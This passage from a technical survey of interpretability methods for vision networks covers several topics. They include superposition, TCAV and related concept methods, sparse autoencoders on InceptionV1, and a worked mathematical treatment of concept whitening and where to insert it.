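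The experiment shows that a trained layer depends on its own axes, but not that people can name what those axes represent. The layer was also frozen, so it could not adapt to the rotation. A network trained with the same rotation from the start could learn weights that cancel it.

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 so the layers could adapt, also training some to match the axes of a reference network and others to avoid them. For every layer, the networks that matched the reference classified more accurately, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this to ReLU and similar functions. But their measure of alignment also reflects what the layer encodes as a whole, so networks trained to avoid the reference may have lost useful information as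 well as useful axes.

If some axes work better than others, separately trained networks might develop similar ones. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report finding consistent axes across networks with different architectures and training objectives, across the brains of different people, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They suggest that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical account in which such axes emerge from the constraints of a hard task.

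Brown and colleagues found much less agreement. They trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights and matched each unit in one to a unit in the other so that the total correlation was as high as possible. Making the layers 32 times wider did not improve the match. Two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones at all but the narrowest widths. Agreement rose only when both networks shared frozen early layers.

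Both findings can hold, because networks may align with certain directions more than others and still differ in how they assign most of their units. A label found for a unit in one network therefore doesn't carry over to the unit with the same number in another, even if the second is a copy of the first trained from a different starting point.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

Even in a layer with special axes, many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One InceptionV1 unit, for example, responds to cats, foxes and cars. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes many such units in AlexNet's first two fully connected layers. For one of them, the synthesized image mixed a yellow dog with a bathtub, whichever image the procedure started from.

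One explanation is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has units. A feature here is any property of the image that later layers can make use of. Suppose a layer has only two units but has to distinguish cats, cars and guitars. The last three columns show units in the next layer that recover one feature each:

| At this position | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat: ReLU(u₁ − u₂) | Car: ReLU(u₂ − u₁) | Guitar: ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 6) |
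|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Guitar | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Faint guitar | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 responds to cats and guitars, and unit 2 to cars and guitars, so both are polysemantic. The two units' values together still distinguish the three objects, unless a cat and a car appear at the same position and their values add up to (5, 5), the vector for a guitar. If this rarely happens, the network can represent a third feature with few errors. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at once.

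The faint guitar in the last row has the same direction as the clear one, but the next layer doesn't detect it. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) raises this kind of case as an objection to treating directions as the basic elements of a network. Scaling a layer's values up or down keeps their direction but can switch later units on or off. Researchers therefore have to check a direction, like a unit, over its whole range of values.

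A concept can also involve several units without superposition. A layer with one unit for stripes and another for horse shapes could represent a zebra by activating both. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of research articles on neural networks, distinguishes this kind of composition from superposition. Composition makes a layer easier to understand because each unit keeps its own meaning. In both cases, though, no single unit represents zebras.

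Superposition could also explain part of the disagreement between Khosla and Brown. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) argues that two networks may encode the same features but mix them into their units differently, in which case comparing units would underestimate what the networks share.

### Fitting a direction to a known concept

If no unit matches a concept, one can look for a direction that does, using labelled images and leaving the network unchanged. Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known method in 2018. It is called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, and it measures whether a class score depends on a concept. To find out whether "zebra" depends on stripes, one would:

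1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images, and record the layer's values for both.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the boundary and points toward the striped images.
3. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate how the zebra score changes when the layer's values move slightly along v.
4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score rises.

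Step 3 uses a directional derivative. If f(x) is the layer's output for image x and h computes the zebra score from it, the derivative is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h gives the rate at which the score changes with each of the layer's values. With a gradient of (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step toward "striped" raises the zebra score. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

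A layer has so many values that a linear classifier can separate almost any two small sets of images, even random ones. A score of 0.8 therefore means little by itself, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many different random sets and test whether the scores differ from those of vectors fitted to random images.

The TCAV score counts only the sign of S, so a concept that barely affects the class can score as high as one that affects it strongly. The vector can also reflect any other feature that distinguishes the concept images. Photographs of airplanes usually contain sky, so a vector for "airplane" may point partly toward "blue". A later section compares the purity of such vectors with that of whitened axes.

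TCAV says nothing about where in the image a concept appears. Fong and Vedaldi addressed this in 2018 with Net2Vec, which learns to outline a concept by combining units. At each position it computes

p = σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ > Tₖ])

Here Aₖ is the value of unit k and Tₖ is its threshold, so the bracket is 1 if the unit is strongly active and 0 if not. The method learns one weight wₖ per unit from images with labelled pixels. The function σ turns the weighted sum into the estimated probability that the position shows the concept.

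Researchers can compare the best single unit directly with the best combination of units. Fong and Vedaldi found that most concepts required several units and that the same unit often helped to encode several concepts. A combination has many more weights to fit than a single unit, so the comparison has to use images held out from fitting.

Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues also published in 2018, explains individual predictions. It starts from the weights w that the final classifier uses for one class and expresses them as a sum of concept vectors:

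w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

Each q is a direction fitted to a concept, each s is a positive number, and r is the remainder that the concepts don't explain. The class score is the product of w and the activation vector a, so each term contributes a separate part of the score.

Suppose an "airfield" class has the weights w = (3, 2), and the concept vectors are (1, 0) for "runway" and (0.6, 0.8) for "airplane". Then w is 1.5 times "runway" plus 2.5 times "airplane". For an image with activations a = (2, 4), the score is 3 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 14. Runway contributes 1.5 × 2 = 3 of this, and airplane contributes 2.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 4) = 11.

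This example leaves no remainder because two vectors are enough to describe any direction in a space with two axes. In a layer with hundreds of units and a short list of concepts, the remainder r can be large, and an explanation that omits it may leave out much of what determined the score. The concept vectors in the example also overlap, so how the score is divided among them depends on which concepts are on the list. Without "runway", the method would attribute more of the score to "airplane".

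### Sparse autoencoders

All three methods need a list of concepts and labelled images. A sparse autoencoder needs neither. It learns a set of directions from the layer's activation vectors, usually more directions than the layer has units, and describes each vector x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ(x) is how active feature i is, and b is a constant vector. Training minimizes the approximation error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the activities.

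In the earlier example with two units, suppose the directions are (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for cars and (0.71, 0.71) for guitars, all of length 1. The autoencoder can accurately reproduce the vector (5, 5) as 5 cats plus 5 cars, with a total activity of 10, or as about 7.1 guitars. The penalty is smaller for the second because its total activity is lower, so the guitar gets its own feature although it has no unit of its own.

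*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the idea to 1990s research on natural images. Olshausen and Field showed that describing images with a few elements from a large set produces elements much like the Gabor filters in a CNN's first layer.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applies sparse autoencoders to the first five layers of InceptionV1, which the Circuits project had studied unit by unit. Its author, Liv Gorton, sampled activation vectors from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Most positions produce only weak activations, so she sampled strongly active ones more often. She trained on 5 billion vectors in total, using autoencoders with two to eight times as many features as units.

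The curve detectors provide the clearest test, because researchers had already measured how they respond to drawn curves. Gorton repeated those measurements on the new features. Some closely matched the known units, and others responded to orientations that no unit covers.

The autoencoders also split some units that had been hard to interpret. Unit 44 in conv2d1, which the Circuits researchers could not categorize, turned out to combine brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters. A boundary detector in mixed3b that preferred fur on one side separated into a general boundary feature and one for fur.

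Another unit in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features but also kept a double-curve one. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was an error, so she trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty. The double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened. This supports her suspicion, but it also shows that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses. She describes the work as a very early report and presents chosen examples, so we can't use it to estimate what share of the features people can interpret.

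*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) reports that sparse autoencoders have since become the default method for extracting concepts from vision models. It states that the method assumes networks encode concepts as directions and that only a few concepts are active at once. The curve detectors may violate the first assumption. If orientation is continuous, as *Structuring Sparsity* suggests, a larger autoencoder could keep adding curve features without ever reaching a correct number.

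The results can also change from one training run to the next. Fel and colleagues reported in 2025 that identical autoencoders trained on similar data can learn very different directions, and proposed a more stable version that builds each direction from data points. Dhimoila and colleagues found a related problem across models. When training only made the overall distributions of features similar, the same features were not necessarily active for the same input. Having matching inputs for as little as 1% of the data was enough to correct this.

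### Comparing units and fitted directions with people

In *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), Colin and colleagues tested whether people find such directions easier to understand than units. They selected 80 units from 43 layers of a 50-layer ResNet. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorization to split the layer's activations on those images into a small set of directions. This method describes each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions, with no negative weights or values, so the parts can add up but not cancel. They then chose the direction that was most often the strongest across these images.

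Participants took the two-photograph test by Borowski and colleagues, in which guessing is right half the time. As a guide, they saw nine images with high values and nine with low values, either for the unit or for the direction. In a first experiment, people could sometimes succeed without finding the pattern, for example if all the high images showed monkeys and none of the low ones did. A second experiment therefore used low images from the same classes as the high ones, or from related classes. A third repeated this with VGG-16. A 2026 revision of the study gives these results:

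| | Single units | Fitted directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, first experiment | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, similar classes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, similar classes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with the directions than with single units in all three experiments, and the advantage grew with depth. Directions were easier to interpret in deeper layers, with correlations between depth and accuracy of 0.35 in the ResNet and 0.38 in VGG. For units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. This fits the survey of InceptionV1, where polysemantic units became common in the later layers.

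A direction that people understand may still have little effect on the network's answer. Colin and colleagues checked this by setting one unit or one direction to zero and measuring the drop in the class score. The 2024 version of the study reported that networks rely significantly more on the directions than on single units. The revision found no significant difference in the ResNet and a small one in VGG, so the main advantage of the directions is that people can interpret them more easily.

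The choice also affects comparisons between networks. People understood the ResNet's fitted directions better than VGG's, but there was no significant difference between the networks' units. The ResNet's directions were spread over more units, which may mean that it uses more superposition. A ranking of networks by how interpretable their units are can therefore partly reflect how much each network mixes its features.

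The design favours the directions somewhat, because each one captures the most common pattern among a unit's top images, while the unit responds to all the patterns. Colin and colleagues also say that their control for similar classes worked only partly. Researchers normally use sparse autoencoders to learn directions from a whole layer, but they did not test such directions, so the table can't show how well people understand them.

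### Which method to use

Single units are the natural starting point for surveying a layer without a list of concepts, especially in the early layers, where fitted directions have less of an advantage. Units also let researchers follow the weights from one layer to the next. A unit's label is safe to use if it still fits images that activate the unit only moderately. If those images show something else, the next step is to look for other directions.

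Fitting a direction is the better choice when the concept is known and the network can't be changed, for example when an auditor examines a finished classifier. TCAV can test whether a class depends on the concept, Net2Vec can locate the concept in an image, and Interpretable Basis Decomposition can break down a class score. If the auditor doesn't know which concepts to look for, a sparse autoencoder can suggest candidates. All of these directions should be checked on new images, and those fitted to labels should also be compared with directions fitted to random labels.

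Retraining the layer makes sense when people need to read the same concepts from the same axes for every new image, and when a high value on one axis must not imply a high value on another. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee such axes. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) points out that Network Dissection depends on interpretable units emerging by themselves, and says that how to train networks to separate concepts better is an open problem. Retraining requires access to the weights and training data. It is suitable for building a classifier that people can inspect, but because it produces a different network, it can't explain what the original network had learned.

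## How concept whitening aligns axes with concepts

Concept whitening (CW) replaces the batch normalization of one layer with a module that subtracts the mean from every activation vector, removes the correlations between units, and rotates the result so that images of each concept get high values on that concept's axis. Training requires images labelled for the network's main task and a separate set of example images for each concept, but neither set needs the other's labels.

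### Why unrelated concepts can point the same way

TCAV and similar methods represent each concept by a direction in a trained network. Chen and colleagues object that unrelated concepts can have almost the same direction in such a network. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite.

Suppose a layer has two units whose mean activations over all images are (10, 10). Images of airplanes average (13, 11), and images of boats average (13, 13). The cosine between these two vectors is 0.997, because both mostly reflect the overall mean. Subtracting that mean leaves (3, 1) for airplanes and (3, 3) for boats, and the cosine falls to 0.89.

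That is still high, and the reason is the shape of the data. Let the covariance matrix be

Σ = [[5, 4], [4, 5]]

Each unit has a variance of 5, and their correlation is 4/5 = 0.8, perhaps because both respond to blue backgrounds. The activation vectors form a long, narrow cloud with a variance of 9 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 1 across it. Anything that raises both activations produces a vector roughly along the cloud's length, so airplanes and boats have similar vectors. Batch normalization divides both activations by √5, which leaves the cosine at 0.89.

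This argument works best against vectors that point from the centre of the data to the average of a concept's images. TCAV's vector is instead perpendicular to a classifier's boundary, and a classifier can account for an elongated data cloud. If two groups are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹a, where a is the difference between their means. Comparing airplanes with the average image gives the direction (11, −7), and comparing boats with it gives (1, 1). The cosine between these directions is only 0.22.

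In practice, researchers fit such classifiers to a few images and hundreds of units, with a penalty on large weights. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that these classifiers favour directions in which the data vary most. If vₖ is the weight on direction k after whitening and λₖ is the variance in that direction before it, the penalty is proportional to

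Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ

In the example, the same weight is penalized a ninth as much along the diagonal as across it. The classifier will therefore rely on the diagonal if the diagonal separates the training images well enough, even if the other direction would work better on new images.

Holstege and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images whose backgrounds usually match the type of bird, using frozen features from the last layer of a 50-layer ResNet. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier got wrong most often. Whitening the features before fitting the classifier made this accuracy 13.5 percentage points higher than with no preprocessing, and 23.6 points higher than with standardization, which rescales each unit separately, as batch normalization does. On a text dataset, MultiNLI, whitening made no significant difference. They suggest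 that the misleading cue in that dataset, negation words, may not be a high-variance feature.

TCAV also fits a linear classifier to a frozen layer, so these results support Chen and colleagues' objection even for fitted concept vectors. The evidence is indirect, because the classifiers predicted the main label from the last layer rather than a concept from an earlier layer. The results also suggest that whitening a copy of the layer's values before fitting the vector could address the problem with less computation than retraining.

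### Removing the correlations

A whitening matrix W turns each vector z into W(z − μ), where μ is the mean. The new covariance is WΣWᵀ, and it has to equal the identity matrix I, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Solving WΣWᵀ = I for Σ gives Σ = (WᵀW)⁻¹, so the condition on W is

WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

In the example, we can meet it by dividing by 3 along the diagonal, where the standard deviation is 3, and leaving the other direction alone. In terms of the two units, this is

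W = [[2/3, −1/3], [−1/3, 2/3]]

Each new coordinate is two thirds of one unit's activation minus one third of the other's, which removes the correlation between the two units. The airplane mean (3, 1) becomes (5/3, −1/3), and the boat mean (3, 3) becomes (1, 1). The cosine between the two means falls from 0.89 to 0.55.

W is not the only matrix that works. If Q is an orthogonal matrix, then QᵀW satisfies the same condition:

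(QᵀW)ᵀ(QᵀW) = WᵀQQᵀW = WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Whitening decorrelates a layer's activations and gives them unit variance, and any rotation preserves both properties. Earlier work used whitening to speed up training and did not choose the rotation with concepts in mind. CW deliberately chooses a rotation that aligns the axes with concepts, whereas Zhou and colleagues only conjectured that batch normalization lets a network's axes rotate during training.

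The W above is the symmetric solution, known as ZCA whitening. It equals DΛ^(−1/2)Dᵀ, where the columns of D are the directions of greatest to least variance and Λ is the diagonal matrix of those variances. *An Investigation into the Stochasticity of Batch Whitening* (2020) describes it as ordinary PCA whitening, Λ^(−1/2)Dᵀ, followed by a rotation back by D. This rotation helps when W has to be averaged over batches. The sign of each direction in D is arbitrary, so rows of the PCA matrix can change sign from one batch to the next, but D appears twice in the ZCA matrix and the signs cancel.

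The choice of W makes no difference to the best possible concept axes, because Q can undo any rotation between one W and another. It matters more for axes without a concept, since ZCA keeps each new coordinate close to an original unit. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, compared several kinds of whitening on small synthetic images, where they knew which pixels mattered. They used 16 methods that score each pixel's importance. On average, the scores were more accurate after symmetric kinds of whitening than after Cholesky whitening, which processes the pixels in a fixed order. But they whitened input images, not a layer inside a network, and the improvement varied considerably between scoring methods.

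### Choosing the rotation

Let mⱼ be the average whitened vector for the images of concept j, and let qⱼ be column j of Q. The value of a vector on axis j is its product with qⱼ. For k concepts, CW looks for the Q that maximizes

q₁ · m₁ + q₂ · m₂ + … + qₖ · mₖ, subject to QᵀQ = I

Each term is the average value of a concept's images on that concept's axis. The constraint keeps the axes perpendicular and of length 1. Without it, one could raise the sum indefinitely by making the q vectors longer, or point two of them in almost the same direction. The main images' values on each axis have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a concept average of 1.64 is 1.64 standard deviations above the mean.

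In the example, the best axes are q₁ = (2, −1)/√5 for airplanes and q₂ = (1, 2)/√5 for boats. For the airplane mean, the value on the first axis is (2 × 5/3 + 1/3)/√5 ≈ 1.64. The whole calculation gives:

| Step | Airplane mean | Boat mean | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | (13, 11) | (13, 13) | 0.997 |
| Mean subtracted | (3, 1) | (3, 3) | 0.89 |
| Batch normalization | (1.34, 0.45) | (1.34, 1.34) | 0.89 |
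| Whitening | (1.67, −0.33) | (1, 1) | 0.55 |
| Whitening and rotation | (1.64, 0.45) | (0.45, 1.34) | 0.55 |

After the rotation, each concept has a higher value on its own axis. This also lowers its values on the other axes overall, because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. The objective has no separate term for this. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) derives a general result for whitened data: rotating the data to minimize its squared distance to target points is equivalent to maximizing an objective that is linear in the rotation matrix Q. In concept whitening (CW), the target for each concept is a point on its own axis.

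The objective doesn't include the main images, so if photographs of kites also score high on the airplane axis, nothing in the concept step lowers their scores.

One also can't tell what a CW axis represents from the signs of its weights on the original units. The airplane axis, for example, equals 0.75 times unit 1 minus 0.60 times unit 2, even though airplanes raise unit 2 above its mean. Subtracting unit 2 removes variation the two units share, such as differences in how blue the background is. Clark and colleagues discuss suppressor variables, which help a model without being informative about the label themselves. Unit 2 does carry some information about airplanes, but its negative weight has a similar cause.

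### Why whitening does not make concepts perpendicular

The rotation left the cosine in the table at 0.55, since turning the whole space can't change the angle between two vectors. For two concepts with centred means a and b, the product of their whitened means is

(Wa) · (Wb) = aᵀWᵀWb = aᵀΣ⁻¹b

This formula depends only on the covariance and the two means, so every valid W and Q gives the same angle. Whitening decorrelates the axes over all the main images, but it doesn't ensure that images of one concept are perpendicular to images of another.

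Whitening can even make perpendicular concepts no longer perpendicular. Suppose, with the same covariance, that one concept has the mean (3, 0) and another (0, 3). Whitening turns these means into (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which have a cosine of −0.8. The units normally rise together, so raising only one is unusual, and whitening exaggerates the difference between them. A concept that scores high on one of the new directions scores low on the other, although the two were originally unrelated.

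If two concepts had the same mean, CW would still give them perpendicular axes. At best, it would put the axes 45 degrees on either side of the shared mean, whose projection onto each axis would be 71% of its length. Correlation between axes and overlap between concepts therefore need to be measured separately. Chen and colleagues found low similarity between the concepts they tested, as a later section explains, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

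### Training the module

In a convolutional layer, CW whitens and rotates the table of activation vectors described in the first section. It then restores the original layout, so each axis again has a feature map.

Training alternates between the main task and the concepts:

1. Run a batch of main images up to the module, calculate μ and W from that batch, and pass QᵀW(z − μ) on to the later layers.
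2. Take an ordinary gradient step on the weights before and after the module to improve classification, with Q fixed.
3. Update running averages of μ and W, which replace the batch values at test time.
4. After every 20th batch, run a batch of images for each concept through the network and update Q, with everything else fixed.

To find W, CW borrows from Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Normalization*, who avoid the slow calculation of eigenvectors. They divide the covariance matrix by the sum of its diagonal entries, tr(Σ), so that the variances in its main directions add up to 1. Starting from P₀ = I, they then repeat

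Pₜ = ½(3Pₜ₋₁ − Pₜ₋₁³ Σ/tr(Σ))

and finally divide P by √tr(Σ) to get W. In the example, tr(Σ) is 10, so the scaled variances are 0.9 and 0.1. The variance of the output changes as follows:

| Iterations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the diagonal | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Across the diagonal | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Directions with more variance reach an output variance of 1 in fewer iterations. In a layer with 512 units, the average direction has 1/512 of the total variance. Its output variance would be about 0.11 after five iterations, the number Huang and colleagues normally use, but close to 1 after ten. Whitening a wide layer with few iterations is therefore approximate and leaves some correlation.

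Updating Q needs a different kind of step. An ordinary gradient step would add a multiple of each concept mean to its axis, after which the axes would no longer be perpendicular. CW uses the Cayley transform, which converts the gradient into a rotation:

Q ← (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹ (I − (η/2)A) Q, with A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

G is the gradient and η is the step size. When the score is a plain mean, the column of G for concept j is −mⱼ, and the columns for axes without a concept are zero. Because Aᵀ = −A, the matrix that multiplies Q is always orthogonal, so Q stays orthogonal after every update.

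If Q starts as the identity in the example, the two concept means on their own axes sum to 5/3 + 1 ≈ 2.67. The update then rotates the axes by 2 arctan(2η/3). With η = 0.3, this is 22.6 degrees, and the sum rises to 2.97. The largest possible sum is 2.98, at a rotation of 26.6 degrees.

Chen and colleagues report that a fixed step size did not work well, so they search for a suitable step size η at each update. They also average G over successive updates, because one batch gives only a rough estimate of each concept's mean. An update usually takes fewer than 20 matrix multiplications and 10 inversions, and they observed no significant slowdown in training. If the network already has batch normalization, they replace it with concept whitening in one layer and train from the existing weights for one more pass over the data.

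### What follows from changing only the rotation

The concept images affect only Q, so they never directly change the filters that produce the layer's features. The concept step can search for a direction in which airplanes stand out, but it can't train the layer to detect them. This explains why the airplane axis in the second layer mostly picked out white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. A loss that trained the filters on concept labels could lead the layer to learn a concept that the main task doesn't need, whereas CW mainly shows how well the existing features can represent that concept.

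Even a concept that the layer doesn't encode has a best axis. Q always has one column per unit, and some orientation always gives the highest sum, even if the concept's images score only slightly above average. Labeling an axis "airplane" before training is therefore no evidence that the axis detects airplanes.

For a single concept and fixed features, the best axis points at the concept's whitened mean. If a is the centred mean before whitening, the value on this axis is proportional to

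aᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)

These are the same weights as in the linear classifier that separates the concept from the average image. With one concept, then, a well-fitted concept vector could find the same direction as CW. Unlike concept vectors, CW places several concepts on perpendicular axes at once, and later layers receive the activations along these axes as input.

Q influences the filters indirectly when a ReLU follows the module. Because the ReLU acts on each axis separately, changing Q changes both the network's answers and the gradients for earlier layers. The layers on both sides of the module can adapt, unlike in Brown and colleagues' rotation experiment. But the main task does not directly reward the filters for keeping airplanes on the airplane axis, so training on it can disturb the alignment, which the next concept step must then restore.

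### When one calculation is enough

Chen and colleagues describe the search for Q as a linear problem with quadratic constraints. Such problems are generally NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all of them efficiently. They conclude that finding the optimum directly is intractable and use gradient steps. But some problems in this class are easy, including the simplest form of this one.

If the features are fixed and an image's score on an axis is the plain mean of its feature map, the concept means are constants. They form a d × d matrix M, with mⱼ as column j and zeros in the columns without a concept. The objective is then tr(QᵀM), the sum of the diagonal entries of QᵀM, which is linear in Q.

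This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, for which *Rotate2Think* (2026) credits the solution to Schönemann (1966). It uses the singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S has non-negative numbers, the singular values, on its diagonal. Substituting this gives

tr(QᵀM) = tr(QᵀUSVᵀ) = tr(S · VᵀQᵀU)

The matrix VᵀQᵀU is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and so the objective can't exceed the sum of the singular values. It reaches this maximum when VᵀQᵀU = I, which means Q = UVᵀ. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) derives the same solution and maximum. In the example, the singular values are 1.96 and 1.02, which add up to 2.98. The values in the table, 1.64 and 1.34, also add up to 2.98, so no other axes could give a larger sum.

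The solution UVᵀ may include a reflection, which a series of Cayley updates can't produce from a pure rotation. *Heterogeneous Sheaf Neural Networks* (2024) gives a correction for problems that allow only rotations. CW needs this correction only if every axis has a concept. If an axis is unused, reversing its sign turns the reflection into a rotation without changing the objective.

In their experiments, Chen and colleagues used a different score, the mean of the feature map after max pooling, which is not linear in the axis. Suppose one pooling window contains two positions with the whitened vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2). With a plain mean, the score on an axis q is q · (1, 1), which is highest for the diagonal direction at 1.41. With max pooling, the score is the larger of 2q₁ and 2q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are now the two coordinates of q. This score is 2 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but only 1.41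 for the diagonal between them. The position of the maximum depends on the axis, so there is no fixed matrix M to decompose, and a gradient method can end up at a local optimum.

One could fix the positions of the maxima, solve for Q with a singular value decomposition, find the new maxima, and repeat. The objective would never decrease, because the maximum in a window is at least as high as the value at the previous position. But the result could depend on the starting point.

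Gradient steps also have an advantage when the simple solution exists. With 7 concepts and 512 units, the decomposition requires only that the other 505 axes be perpendicular to the concept axes and to each other. Recalculating them every 20 batches could rearrange most of the layer's output, which the later layers depend on. A Cayley update rotates only within the space spanned by the concept axes and the columns of the gradient, and this space has at most 14 dimensions here. The features also change during training, so it makes sense to adjust Q gradually even if one could find the best Q for a single moment.

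### The benefits and costs of whitening itself

Some of the module's effects come from whitening alone. Huang and colleagues improved accuracy moderately by replacing batch normalization with their approximate whitening. In an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet, the top-1 error fell from 29.76% to 29.34% with one replacement at the start of the network, and to 28.86% with a second one before the final classifier. Replacing every batch normalization layer gave 29.30%, so most of the benefit didn't require whitening in every layer.

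The extra computation is also moderate. Huang and colleagues measured the time for a forward and a backward pass with 128 units. Whitening with five iterations took 13.9 milliseconds, about as long as a 3×3 convolution at 13.6, while a version of whitening that calculates eigenvectors took 35.0. After training, the whitening matrix is fixed, and one can merge it with a neighbouring convolution. The same applies to QᵀW in CW, which is a 1×1 convolution with a bias and can merge with the convolution before it. The finished network therefore needs no more computation than the original.

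Whitening gives every direction the same variance, however small it was before, so the main risk is that it amplifies directions that contain little but noise. In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) prove that after full whitening the k strongest of d directions contribute exactly k/d of the average squared length of a vector. In the example, the diagonal's share falls from 90% to 50%. In the image and text embeddings they measured, the strongest directions contributed 66–69% before whitening and 9–27% afterwards.

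The proof holds for any data, so it applies to a fully whitened layer of a CNN. The percentages don't carry over, because Ahnouch and Elaachak whitened the final outputs of models such as CLIP and DINOv2 after training, whereas in CW the filters and later layers can adapt to the whitening. The values on a single concept axis don't depend on the length of the whole vector. But the cosine between two complete activation vectors depends on all directions, so weak ones can affect measurements of how similar two concepts are.

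Weak directions can contain useful information, such as whether an image is unusual. Ahnouch and Elaachak used the length of whitened vectors to detect images from outside the dataset they had fitted the whitening to. With one CLIP model and everyday photographs as the reference, this gave an AUC of 0.895. The weak directions alone gave 0.896, while the strong ones alone gave 0.414, which is worse than guessing.

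The danger is greater when there are too few examples to estimate the covariance. A layer with 512 units has 131,328 variances and covariances. A batch of 32 images with 7×7 feature maps supplies only 1,568 activation vectors, and vectors from neighbouring positions are often similar. By chance, some directions may then appear to have almost no variance, and exact whitening would multiply them by very large numbers. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem in their probes with shrinkage, which adjusts the estimated variances before whitening.

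Stopping the iterations early has a similar effect, because they amplify weak directions more slowly. In a VGG network on CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues found significantly worse test accuracy with seven iterations than with five. An older method with exact whitening became unstable when they whitened groups of 32 or more units together. In CW, more iterations remove more of the correlation between axes but also amplify more noise. Removing all correlation can also be undesirable when the concepts occur together, as airplanes and sky do.

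In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the combined module had little effect on accuracy. They added it to four networks for classifying scenes and averaged the results over five runs, each with three random concepts, and over different layers:

| Top-1 accuracy on Places365 | Original | With CW |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 with batch normalization | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet, 18 layers | 54.5% | 53.9% |
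| ResNet, 50 layers | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet, 161 layers | 55.3% | 55.5% |

Balanced accuracy, which gives benign and malignant cases equal weight, rose from 71.65% to 72.26% on images of skin lesions. Chen and colleagues suggest that whitening may have reduced overfitting by acting as a regularizer. They did not test whitening without the concept rotation, so it is unclear which part produced the gain. On Places365, the networks with CW were also trained for one more pass over the data than the originals, which could account for gains as small as 0.2 points or hide a small loss.

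## Choosing the layer, the concepts and the images

Before training, a user of concept whitening has to choose a layer for the module, a way to reduce each feature map to one number, the concepts, and the images that illustrate them. Chen and colleagues tested most of these choices on ResNet-18, with scenes from Places365 and concepts mostly from MS COCO.

### The insertion layer

The layer where the module is inserted limits what an axis can represent. Chen and colleagues trained axes for "airplane", "bed" and "person" together and sorted the Places365 validation images by their values on each axis. With the module in layer 2, the top "airplane" images showed the white or grey objects on blue mentioned earlier. The top "bed" images had warm colours, such as orange and yellow, and the top "person" images had dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light. With the module in layer 16, the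 top images on each axis showed the concept itself.

This is partly due to the receptive field. The rule from the first section gives a width of 19 pixels for layer 2 of ResNet-18, 179 for layer 12 and 371 for layer 16. A patch 19 pixels wide can contain a piece of an orange blanket, but rarely a whole bed.

To find which parts of an image affected its value on an axis, Chen and colleagues moved a 32×32 covering patch across the image in steps of 5 pixels and recorded where the value fell most. In layer 2, the important areas contained colours and textures. In layer 12, the "horse" axis depended on areas that looked like horses' legs, and the "person" axis mainly on hands and faces. In layer 16, the "horse" axis depended on the horse's body and the "person" axis on the face. When a photograph showed both a person and a book, each axis depended on the correct area.

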